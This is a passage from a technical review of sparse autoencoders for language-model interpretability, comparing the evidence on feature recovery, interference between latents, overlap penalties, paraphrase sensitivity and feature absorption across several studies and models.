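| BeFOND | 23% | 2% |
| best encoder with one fixed projection | 14% | 6% |

The lawn is equally wet in both cases. The wetter roof makes rain likely, and because rain would explain the wet lawn, the sprinkler becomes less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. An encoder that reads each feature through one fixed projection can't fully reproduce it, which is one source of the amortisation gap. Vafaii and colleagues prove that no such encoder gives the exact probability of a feature whose direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it. Their proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not Top-K, where a latent's activity also depends on the other latents' scores.

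BeFOND also rescales its dictionary updates so that common and rare features are learned at the same rate. Ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly. The base frequencies in SynthSAEBench differ by a factor of 800, so the slowest part of the dictionary would take at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser most autoencoders use, reduces that bound to about 28. The proofs of these results hold the codes fixed, and the equal rate also requires the model's assumed frequencies to match the inferred ones, so the results describe training only approximately.

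Both changes seem to matter. In 256 dimensions, removing the interactions between latents lowered MCC from 0.69 to 0.28. Another iterative method, which learned its dictionary with Adam, had an MCC of 0.71 with 4,096 latents and 0.78 with 16,384, while BeFOND had 0.81 and 0.90. With 4,096 latents, iterative inference alone was no better than BatchTopK.

SynthSAEBench suits BeFOND in that the benchmark's features vary little in strength, and BeFOND's latents represent each feature as either absent or present at a fixed strength. BeFOND is slow, using 200 inference steps per input in some of these tests.

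The advantage was smaller in one test on Gemma 2 2B, where Vafaii and colleagues used 524,288 latents and predicted labels from a single latent with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka. The gap was wider in a test of changing one fact about an entity without changing others, where BeFOND scored 0.83 and BatchTopK scored 0.75. These results partly address the old concern that a stronger encoder would find features the model itself can't use, but they don't show that the latents match the model's true features.

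### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can at least check whether two autoencoders trained on a real model from different random starts find the same directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that the MCC between two learned dictionaries be a standard measure. They tested it on 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained dictionaries with the correct width and k. Top-K had an MCC of 0.97 with the true features, and the MCC between its runs settled at a similar value.

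The standard L1 autoencoder had an MCC of 0.63 with the true features. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 in this test, so the autoencoder did only slightly better than chance on this measure.

When the width is right, two runs that both recover the true features must also agree with each other. If two latents each have a cosine of at least 0.97 with the same feature, each is within about 14 degrees of it. They are therefore within about 28 degrees of each other, which is a cosine of at least 0.88. Low agreement means that at least one run missed some true features, but two runs can also agree because they share the same error.

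The relation weakens when the width is wrong:

| Latents | True features | MCC with the true features | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, nearly every feature has a good latent, but the 80 spare latents differ from run to run. Two dictionaries can therefore have low agreement even when both contain all the true features. In the second row, the latents can't cover all the features, and both scores are lower.

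Frequency also affects agreement. Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten clusters of 80, whose frequencies followed a power law. The number of latents a cluster received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4. With 80 latents in all, this rule gives the most common cluster about 38 latents and the rarest cluster one or two. Common features therefore received a larger share of the latents than their share of occurrences, but no cluster had enough latents for all its features.

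On Pythia-160M, Top-K runs had an average agreement of 0.80. The average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

A latent can have the right decoder direction and still be useless for detecting its feature. Bal tested for this in the toy network with 22 represented features in 8 dimensions. For each feature, Bal took the latent with the highest absolute cosine and presented 500 inputs containing only that feature. Bal recorded how often the latent was active, then set it to zero and measured the change in the network's output for that feature and for the others.

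With k = 4, all 22 features had a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. Setting the matched latent to zero typically changed the target output about 134 times as much as the average other output. But two of the 22 latents were never active on their features, so setting them to zero had no effect, even though their cosines were above 0.999. Eighteen features met the 0.90 threshold with k = 13, and three of their latents were also never active on their features.

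The paper's headline figure of 77% inert comes from an earlier run with k = 13. It counts 17 of 22 nearest matches, only one of which had passed the bar. At k = 13, the first set of runs recovered an average of 11% of features and the second recovered 82% (18 of 22), so percentages from such a small test mean little.

The two inert latents at k = 4 arose because the toy network stored two pairs of features in opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one latent for each pair. The latent for features 1 and 8 points along feature 1 and is active whenever feature 1 is. Its cosine with feature 8 is almost exactly −1, so its score on that feature is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The same happened with features 0 and 5.

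Ignoring the sign therefore counted one latent as recovering two features. Using the signed cosine would have ruled out the match with feature 8, and one-to-one matching would have assigned the latent to only one of the two features. Setting the latent to a negative value can still steer the network towards feature 8, but the autoencoder never produces such a value itself.

Bal attributes other failures to competition for the Top-K slots. In the second set of runs, the evidence for this seems to rest on one feature, with a cosine of 0.924. That feature counted as recovered but inert when the code ran on Windows but not when the same code ran on Linux, because tiny rounding differences moved it across the thresholds. An inactive latent also isn't enough to establish rank interference, since it may be off because its score is negative.

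### Comparing the results

The table shows how different the tests are. The results in the last column use different scales and can't be ranked against one another.

| Test | Dimensions | Features | Latents | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 | share with a close nearest latent | 99.9% for Top-K, almost none for others |
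| same, long-tailed frequencies | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 | same | 43% for Top-K, 7–9% for others |
| Vafaii and colleagues, narrow | 768 | 16,384 | 4,096 | MCC | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| same, full width | 768 | 16,384 | 16,384 | MCC | 0.48 to 0.90 |
| Song and colleagues | 8 | 16 | 16 | MCC | 0.97 for Top-K |
| Bal, k = 4 | 8 | 22 | 128 | share with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 | 100% for Top-K |

Frequency has the clearest effect, because the two tests by Korznikov and colleagues keep the dimensions, the width and the average number of active features the same. Making some features rare cut Top-K's recovery by more than half. The same change raised the other designs' recovery from almost nothing to 7–9%, because it made a few features common enough to learn.

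Heavy cross-talk alone doesn't prevent a single-pass encoder from learning the directions. In the 3,200-feature test, Top-K found nearly every direction, even though cross-talk was at least as strong relative to the features as in the earlier phase-diagram experiment, which found no complete recovery with eight active features in 64 dimensions. The earlier failure more likely came from the basic ReLU design, the weak penalties or the lack of a method for reviving latents, although that experiment's stricter cosine threshold of 0.95 also lowered the score.

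The differences in scoring don't explain every disagreement. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues measured a nearest cosine of 0.32 or 0.49 for BatchTopK, depending on k, and ranked Matryoshka last. Vafaii and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.73 or 0.54 for BatchTopK, depending on width, and ranked Matryoshka higher at both widths. Nearest matching is more lenient than one-to-one matching over the same features, so it should have produced the higher numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* doesn't give the width of its dictionaries on this benchmark. A dictionary much narrower than the set of features could explain low averages over all features, but Top-K could not have reached 0.83 with such a dictionary. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from training, and dead latents are the obvious thing to check.

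## Interference measured in autoencoders trained on a language model

In autoencoders trained on a language model, researchers can measure how much the decoder directions overlap and how often latents are active together, although they can't compare the latents with the true features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) combines the two measurements because an overlap affects a reconstruction only when both latents are active.

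### Overlap weighted by use

For two latents whose decoder directions dᵢ and dⱼ have length 1, effective interference is the overlap multiplied by the average product of the activations. At least one of the two latents is off on most inputs, so the average splits into two factors:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

Here ρᵢⱼ is the overlap dᵢ·dⱼ, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average of zᵢzⱼ on those inputs.

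| Pair | Overlap | Active together | Average product | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frequent and weak | 0.2 | 10% of inputs | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| rare and strong | 0.2 | 0.1% of inputs | 50 | 0.01 |
| never together | 0.9 | never | none | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same effective interference, but one has a small effect on one in ten inputs and the other has a large effect on one in a thousand. Costa and Tolooshams therefore report the factors as well as their product.

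Overlap alone doesn't account for how often two latents are active together. If exactly 40 of 16,384 latents are active on each input, the average pair is active together on about 6 inputs in a million, so an unweighted average mostly describes pairs that are almost never active together. Lee and colleagues use the largest overlap in a dictionary as their measure, which can depend on a single pair. They consider a released autoencoder unreliable if this overlap exceeds a limit, which is about 0.50 for 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions. Two near-copies of one latent would exceed it even if they were never active on the same input.

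### What the cross-terms add up to

Effective interference also has a direct meaning for the reconstruction ĥ. Leaving out the constant offset, the average squared length of ĥ, which Costa and Tolooshams call its energy, is

average of ‖ĥ‖² = Σ (average of zᵢ²) + Σ Iᵢⱼ, with the second sum over all ordered pairs of different latents.

A positive Iᵢⱼ lengthens the reconstruction and counts as constructive, while a negative one shortens it and counts as destructive. The sign alone doesn't determine whether interference helps or hurts the reconstruction, because the error, ‖ĥ‖² − 2h·ĥ + ‖h‖², also depends on how well ĥ lines up with h.

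The earlier example in which Top-K selected the wrong latents makes this concrete. The directions were (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and features 1 and 3 had values 1 and 1.1. Two codes reconstruct that activation exactly:

| Code | Sum of squared activations | Cross-terms | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct: latents 1 and 3, at 1 and 1.1 | 2.21 | −1.76 | 0.45 |
| wrong: latents 2 and 3, at 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

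Because the correct code has strong destructive interference and the wrong one has none, low effective interference is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the right latents.

### How an encoder balances cross-talk

The encoder has to work out each latent's value from an activation to which all the active latents contribute. Costa and Tolooshams derive what this requires in three steps:

1. Write the activation, measured from the offset, as its reconstruction plus a residual: h = Σ zⱼdⱼ + r.
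2. The value of an active latent is its score, zᵢ = uᵢ·h + bᵢ, where uᵢ is its row of encoder weights.
3. Substitute the first equation into the second and move everything to one side:

0 = (uᵢ·dᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ (uᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ + uᵢ·r, with the sum over all j other than i.

The first term is the error in the latent's response to its own direction. The sum is cross-talk, which here comes from other active latents rather than from true features. The third term is the bias, and the last is the encoder's response to the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

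These terms add up to zero for every active latent by algebra alone. To get predictions, Costa and Tolooshams assume that the code is the best possible one for the set of active latents, so the residual has a dot product of zero with every active decoder direction. If the encoder is also tied, meaning that it reuses the decoder directions, the last term is zero and the other three must add up to zero.

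Suppose latent 1 has the decoder direction (1, 0) and latent 2 has (0.5, 0.87), so their dot product is 0.5. On three equally common inputs, latent 1 should equal 2 each time, while latent 2 equals 0, 1 and 2.

| Encoder for latent 1 | Latent 2 at 0 | Latent 2 at 1 | Latent 2 at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| decoder direction, (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| same, with a bias of −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| same, multiplied by 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
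| separate direction, (1, −0.58) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The plain encoder in the top row can't remove the cross-talk, so it can satisfy the balance only if the decoder directions change. With two active latents, the overlap must be zero. With more than two, positive and negative overlaps could cancel on one input, but not on every input if the activations vary enough.

Training tends to reduce the overlap between latents that are active together. For an input with exactly two active latents, Costa and Tolooshams prove that a small gradient step multiplies their overlap by about 1 − 2η‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖², where η is the learning rate. With an overlap of 0.5, activations of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the overlap falls to 0.49. This happens only when both latents are active, so pairs that are rarely active together can keep their overlap. The effect also depends on decoder directions having length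 1. If the lengths can shrink, training pushes two equally active latents with an overlap of 0.5 together once both lengths are below about 0.82, which fits the earlier finding that weight decay encourages useful overlap in toy models.

A second solution is to add a bias. In the example, the average cross-talk is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so a bias of −0.5 cancels it. Because the bias is the same on every input, it overcorrects when latent 2 is off and undercorrects when latent 2 is strong.

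The encoder can also change its gain, the length of its weight vector. Here the required gain is 1/(1 + 0.5/2) = 0.8. The gain must be below 1 when the average cross-talk is positive and above 1 when it is negative. Like the bias, the gain is exactly right only for the average case.

A separate encoder direction can remove the cross-talk between two latents even when their decoder directions overlap. For example, the vector (1, −0.58) has a dot product of 1 with latent 1's decoder direction and 0 with latent 2's. But the ideal encoder direction depends on which other latents are active, so no single encoder is ideal for every combination, which is one source of the amortisation gap.

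### Twenty autoencoders on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 40. They combined four designs with five encoders and trained each autoencoder on 200 million tokens. The table shows the share of variance that the reconstructions missed on held-out text.

| Encoder | Top-K | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
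|---|---|---|---|---|
| tied | 11.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| tied, with bias | 8.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| tied, with gain | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| tied, with both | 8.5% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| separate directions, no bias | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

A bias alone achieved 82% to 98% of the improvement from separate encoder directions. Cancelling average cross-talk may therefore be most of what an encoder needs to do, although a bias also changes which latents are active. Separate directions left more latents dead, up to 17.6% with JumpReLU.

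During training, the average squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose in all four designs, while squared effective interference peaked and then fell. The rise in overlap is unsurprising because the decoders started from random directions, whose average overlap is already close to the minimum.

The fall in effective interference is more informative, but it could come from weaker or less frequent joint activity as well as from smaller overlaps. Plotting joint activity and overlap separately gives better evidence. In the plain tied autoencoders, the pairs with the most joint activity had overlaps close to zero or slightly negative. When the encoder had a bias, a free gain or its own directions, some of those pairs had clearly positive overlaps. The balance condition predicts this, since those encoders can deal with cross-talk in other ways.

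The learned biases and gains also came close to their predicted values, with an average difference of 0.03 to 0.06 for Top-K and BatchTopK, and 0.11 to 0.15 for Matryoshka and JumpReLU. This is a limited test because Costa and Tolooshams calculate each prediction from the trained autoencoder's own overlaps and activations, and the balance equation always holds. In the models with a bias, this difference is exactly the residual term, so a close match shows that the term is small, not that training set the bias to cancel cross-talk.

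Autoencoders with separate encoder directions had the most constructive interference. Their cross-terms totaled roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's energy when signs were ignored and 15–25% when signs were included. If these totals were 45% and 20%, for example, constructive terms would add 32.5% and destructive terms would subtract 12.5%. In the plain tied autoencoders, constructive and destructive terms nearly cancelled, so a small net value doesn't necessarily mean there is little interference.

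Chance overlaps could produce a total as large as the measured 40–50%. By a rough calculation, 40 equally active latents with random directions in 768 dimensions would have cross-terms of about 110% of the energy, ignoring signs. The figure would be about 55% if the activations followed an exponential distribution, with many weak values and a few strong ones. Chance does not explain the net value, which would be close to zero for random directions. Latents that are active together must therefore point in similar directions more often than chance would suggest.

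The model may store related features along similar directions, as the toy networks did with the months, or the autoencoder may have mixed correlated features. Mixing is plausible because an L0 of 40 is well below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favoured for two other models. The Pythia measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

For pairs of latents with a lot of joint activity, the dot product between one latent's encoder weights and the other's decoder direction stayed close to zero, even when the two decoder directions overlapped. Decoder overlap is therefore a poor measure of interference between two latents in the encoder when the encoder and decoder directions are separate.

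Similar patterns appeared in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. Released autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M also had substantial interference, generally more than the ones Costa and Tolooshams trained. All of these used separate encoder directions, so they can't be used to confirm the effect of changing the encoder.

### Stable totals and unstable dictionaries

The theory treats the set of active latents as fixed, but training constantly changes it, partly through rank interference. The result about gradient steps covers one input, two active latents and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used 40 active latents, large batches and the Adam optimiser. The experimental results agree with the predicted tendency but don't show that it was the only cause.

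A bigger limit is that effective interference describes only the dictionary learned in one training run. Costa and Tolooshams repeated the training-curve experiment with three random seeds and got similar interference curves, even though most of the latents differed between runs. The average cosine between a latent and its nearest counterpart in another run was 0.71 for JumpReLU, 0.55 for Top-K and 0.43 for Matryoshka.

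Effective interference can also be the same for a wrong dictionary and the correct one, even when their plain overlap differs. In the earlier example with dogs and labradors, the correct directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and absorption changed the labrador latent to (0.71, 0.71). The correct latents don't overlap, so their effective interference is zero. The absorbing latents overlap by 0.71, but their effective interference is also zero because they are never active together.

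### Penalising overlap directly

This gives some support to training methods that penalise decoder overlap whether or not the latents are active together. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds such a penalty to a BatchTopK autoencoder. At each training step, the method divides the latents at random into groups of 8,192 and finds each latent's highest cosine with any other latent in its group. The penalty is the mean of the squares of these cosines. In the dog example, the penalty pushes the labrador latent back towards (0, 1), and accurate reconstruction then requires the dog latent to be active on labradors again.

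They measured both absorption and composition, in which one latent represents a combination such as "red square" instead of leaving "red" and "square" to separate latents. These are the results on layer 20 of two language models at an L0 of 70:

| Model and design | Explained variance | Average cosine with nearest latent | Absorption rate | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.490 |
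| same, with overlap penalty | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.340 |
| same, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.349 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.461 |
| same, with overlap penalty | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.316 |
| same, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.323 |

The penalty cut absorption by more than half and reduced explained variance by less than one percentage point. Computing the penalty only every fifth step limited the extra training time to 4–11%. That is a good result for such a simple change. But the Matryoshka autoencoders had far less absorption even though their directions overlapped more, so reducing overlap can't be the whole solution.

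The penalty also helped in a test that sets latents to zero to remove an unwanted association, such as a profession classifier's reliance on gender. The score rose from 0.308 to 0.322 on Gemma and from 0.103 to 0.151 on Llama, but Matryoshka scored higher on both, at 0.385 and 0.191. The accuracy of latent descriptions and of predictions made from a few latents stayed about the same.

Two of the other reported gains are less convincing. One is a drop in the composition score, which measures how well a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild the decoder directions from shared parts. Directions that hardly overlap have few parts in common, so the penalty would lower this score even if the latents matched the model's features no better.

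Korznikov and colleagues also report that 9% of the penalised latents were unique, compared with 1.5% for BatchTopK. They counted a latent as unique if its cosine with every latent in the other dictionary was below 0.2. By a rough calculation, a random direction on Gemma would typically have a cosine of only 0.09 with the nearest latent in that dictionary, so a meaningless latent would also count as unique.

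The penalty could also make the latents less accurate. If a model stores January and February along similar directions, correct latents for them must overlap, but the penalty pushes them apart. A nearest cosine of 0.112 is close to the random level and may be lower than the overlap between the model's own features. The measurements can't show how often the penalty separates latents that should overlap.

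Several papers propose more selective methods. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises a latent only if a few other directions can rebuild it, on the grounds that such a latent is probably a blend. *C²R* (2026) argues that absorption is a problem with when latents activate, so it penalises redundancy in the activations instead of the decoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) aims to make different training runs agree by regularising the conditioning of the dictionary.

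Other methods change how the autoencoder computes its latents. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder weights and another's decoder direction. This overlap produces the cross-talk in the balance condition. The paper reports that the penalty greatly reduced the number of unused latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, so the latents chosen in succession for each input contribute nearly orthogonal information, while directions across the whole dictionary can still overlap.

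### Overlap and interventions

Which latents are active together on ordinary text matters less when someone sets a latent by hand, because this can create combinations that never occur in the text. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) studies this case. Changing one latent by δ changes the activation's dot product with each other latent's direction by δ times the overlap between the two directions. The total squared spill-over is therefore δ² times the sum of the latent's squared overlaps. The paper uses this to derive an upper bound on how far the model's output can differ from its output under an intervention with no spill-over.

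The bound can't get close to zero for a large dictionary. With 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the summed squared overlaps average at least 27 per latent, compared with about 28 for random directions. A penalty can remove the excess above this minimum, but it can't make all the latents independent. The bound also assumes that the model reads every direction linearly, so it may overstate the harm if small changes don't affect later layers.

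Miller and colleagues penalised the squared overlap between every pair of latents in a random sample of 1,024, drawn at each step. They started from a trained Top-K autoencoder and fine-tuned it on mathematical word problems. They then froze its decoder, inserted the autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the language model around it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn to use nearly orthogonal directions, not whether those directions were its original features.

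The intervention tests used 12 latents for male first names. Each intervention turned off the latent for the name in the text and activated another at a fixed value of 200, which gave 3,960 cases across 30 word problems. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly. In tests on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties also made it easier to insert a name.

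A successful name swap shows that an intervention works, but not that it leaves everything else unchanged. Two other metrics test this by measuring the share of the original answer that remains, in order, in the new answer, and the divergence between the latents used in the two answers, where lower is better.

| Penalty coefficient | Share of answer preserved | Divergence in latents used |
|---|---|---|
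| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty improved both measures slightly, while the weaker ones made both worse. If overlap were the main cause of unwanted changes, each reduction in overlap should have helped. The results on animal names and locations were also mixed, although the strongest penalty preserved more of the answers about animals (0.819 against 0.761).

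The autoencoder trained with the strongest penalty also used only about two thirds as many latents as the one trained without a penalty. Fewer latents form fewer pairs that can interfere, so part of the improvement may come from the smaller number of latents in use rather than from better-separated directions.

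## Features lost to ranking in real models

Researchers have no list of a real model's features, so they need another way to tell when a latent should be active. They can reword a text without changing its meaning, or use labels that anyone can check, such as the first letter of a word.

### Paraphrases

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts with the same semantic properties as a latent's activating examples. Many interpretable latents often failed to activate on the new texts. Human reviewers confirmed that the missed texts resembled the originals.

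In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Top-K autoencoders. They define feature sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it. A latent can become inactive on the paraphrase because other latents push it out of the top k, or because it stays in the top k with a score of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to zero.

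Suppose k is 3 and four latents score 4.0, 2.5, 0.9 and 0.8 on the original text. The third latent's margin, its score minus the highest rejected score, is only 0.1. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 4.1, 2.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the fourth latent outranks the third, although the third's score has hardly changed. If the scores instead become 4.1, 2.4, −0.1 and −0.3, the third latent stays in the top three, but the ReLU sets it to zero.

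Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small at three widths and three values of k, with three random seeds per combination. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand. The table shows averages over the three widths for rare latents, meaning those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs where ranks k and k + 1 differ by less than 0.01 |
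|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Over the same range, reconstruction error in the widest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Average sensitivity varied little with dictionary width, at 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from narrowest to widest. In the main comparison, sensitivity stayed above 0.95 for latents active on at least half of the activations.

A larger k keeps more latents active, but the added latents are weaker and their scores lie closer together. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, the average gap between scores at the cutoff is proportional to 1/k, and quadrupling k would by itself raise the share of tiny gaps from 10% to about 35%.

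Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell with width in seven kinds of autoencoder. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 result, but the two could be compatible because a wider dictionary may contain more rare latents, which would lower the overall average even if sensitivity stayed the same within each frequency group. Huang and colleagues also saw a small drop, from 0.672 to 0.647, when they quadrupled the width on Gemma 2 9B with k fixed at 64.

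### How much of the loss comes from ranking?

A latent's margin on the original text predicts whether it will drop out. Huang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed active (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers.

They also divided the cases into eight groups by margin. The dropout rate was 94% in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6% in the farthest. These rates would imply an AUROC of about 0.90 rather than 0.728, so they probably cover a different set of cases. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, so they seem to include every selected latent, even those never active because their scores were zero or less. The AUROC of 0.728 is the safer figure.

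A small margin also doesn't show that competition caused the dropout. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, where latents don't compete for rank, the dropout rate still fell from 62% near the threshold to 1.5% far above it.

At high k, competition may not be the main constraint. Huang and colleagues note that the k-th highest score is often negative when k is large. On such inputs, every latent with a positive score stays active, so rank interference is impossible and Top-K behaves like a plain ReLU. The paper defines the two kinds of dropout separately but doesn't quantify each one's contribution, so the share of lost sensitivity due to ranking is unknown.

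The share of inputs with tiny gaps is also a poor guide to sensitivity. An autoencoder for Qwen2.5-1.5B had tiny gaps on 74% of inputs, more than any GPT-2 autoencoder in the study, yet its rare latents had a sensitivity of 0.929.

Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoders on single-token activations but tested them on activations averaged over up to 64 tokens, which is the experiment's biggest weakness. Averaging weakens a feature that appears on only one token and mixes it with features from the other tokens. In one control, rare latents that were active on a text were also active 45% of the time on a paraphrase of an unrelated text, a very high rate for latents that are supposed to be active on at most 5% of activations. The experiment doesn't measure sensitivity on single tokens, which could therefore be quite different.

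The rare group also leaves out the rarest latents. In the widest dictionary with k = 128, nearly three quarters of the live latents were active on less than 0.5% of activations, too few for a reliable estimate.

### When a paraphrase removes the feature

A latent that turns off when a text is paraphrased may be behaving correctly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced. In one of the paraphrase pairs, the original begins with the phrase "Story highlights" and the paraphrase omits it, so a latent for that phrase should be inactive on the paraphrase.

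Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which means that a sensitivity of 0.5 doesn't imply that the autoencoder is wrong half the time. The problem may not explain the effect of k, because every autoencoder was tested on the same paraphrases. It could if a larger k leaves room for latents that represent finer details of wording. Comparing paraphrases that keep a latent's key word with paraphrases that replace it would test this.

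The objection applies less to the method of Tian and colleagues, because the new texts imitate the latent's own activating examples. If all of those examples contain a certain word, the new texts probably will too.

### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues tried to fix this problem by adding a loss term. For each latent active on the original text, the loss compares its score on the paraphrase with a smooth average of the scores just below the cutoff. If the latent's score doesn't exceed that average by at least 0.01, the loss pushes it up relative to those scores. The table compares this method with others at k = 128, using the same paraphrases the researchers used to choose their settings.

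| Training method | Sensitivity of rare latents | Reconstruction error | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| make the whole active sets agree | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| widen the gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| ranking loss | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Widening the gap halved the share of inputs with tiny gaps but made sensitivity much worse. The ranking loss left that share unchanged but raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on 1,712 new text pairs.

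Part of this gain may come from latents simply activating more often. In a separate check, the ranking loss raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase by 6.5 points, from 0.690 to 0.755, but it also raised their activity on unrelated paraphrases by 5.5 points, from 0.452 to 0.507. The loss therefore did little to help latents distinguish the correct paraphrase from an unrelated one.

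The results on other models were weaker. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma, where far fewer inputs had tiny gaps.

### Absorption in Gemma

In the usual account of absorption, the parent latent's encoder subtracts the child feature's direction until the parent's score reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues examined this in 36 open autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, half with Top-K gates and half with ReLU gates. They used about 169,000 tokens labelled by first letter, so "starts with s" could be a parent and "starts with st" its child.

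A token counted as absorbed if a linear probe identified its first letter, none of the letter's main latents were active, and another active latent carried much of the letter's direction. Absorption reached 22–32% in the widest Top-K autoencoders with an L0 of 20 to 40. It was at most 2.4% in every Top-K autoencoder with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in the ReLU autoencoders.

Zhang and colleagues then measured the parent's score on tokens where only a child latent was active. With k = 20, the score was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent, so these are cases of rank interference.

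Most of the lost parent latents rank far below the cutoff. With k of 80 or more, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so slightly raising k in a trained autoencoder would not bring them back. Training a new autoencoder with a larger k does reduce absorption, so k seems to matter mainly by changing the dictionary and encoder learned in training.

In the usual account, which assumes a ReLU and an L1 penalty, a parent latent adds to the penalty until its score reaches zero. With Top-K, it contributes nothing once its score falls below the cutoff, so the reconstruction loss stops pushing the score down on that input. The encoder only has to lower the parent's score enough for other latents to outrank it, so the scores can still contain some evidence of the general feature when the sparse code contains none. This evidence is weak because the parent's score is only in the top 1–4%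 of a dictionary that may have 65,000 latents.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the encoder directions of parents and children are nearly orthogonal. This doesn't rule out subtraction, because absorption is spread over many latents, about 79 per letter in one of the widest autoencoders. If the parent's encoder completely subtracted one orthogonal child direction, its cosine with the child's encoder would be −0.71, but if it subtracted 79 such directions equally, its cosine with each would be only −0.11.

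### Overlapping concepts and the effect of k

The latent that takes over from a parent often isn't strictly a child. In one dictionary of about 4,000 latents with k = 40, the main latent for s missed 682 test tokens that start with s. One other latent absorbed 306 of them. It responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "estanding" and "isStatic", and only 56% of the tokens it responds to start with s. The features "starts with s" and "contains st" overlap, but neither is a subset of the other.

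Across all the autoencoders, about half of an absorbing latent's tokens started with a different letter, which is good evidence that absorption doesn't require strictly nested features. Zhang and colleagues also report that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents had an active region mostly inside its parent's. This is less informative, because absorption by definition turns the parent off where the absorbing latent is active.

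Raising k exchanges absorption for a different problem, as these results for a dictionary of about 65,000 latents show:

| k | Parent also active when a child latent is | Share of the parent's tokens that start with its letter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 80% |
| 160 | 91% | 42% |
| 640 | 99% | 16% |

At k = 640, a letter's main latent was active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. It rarely missed its own letter, but was nearly useless for identifying that letter.

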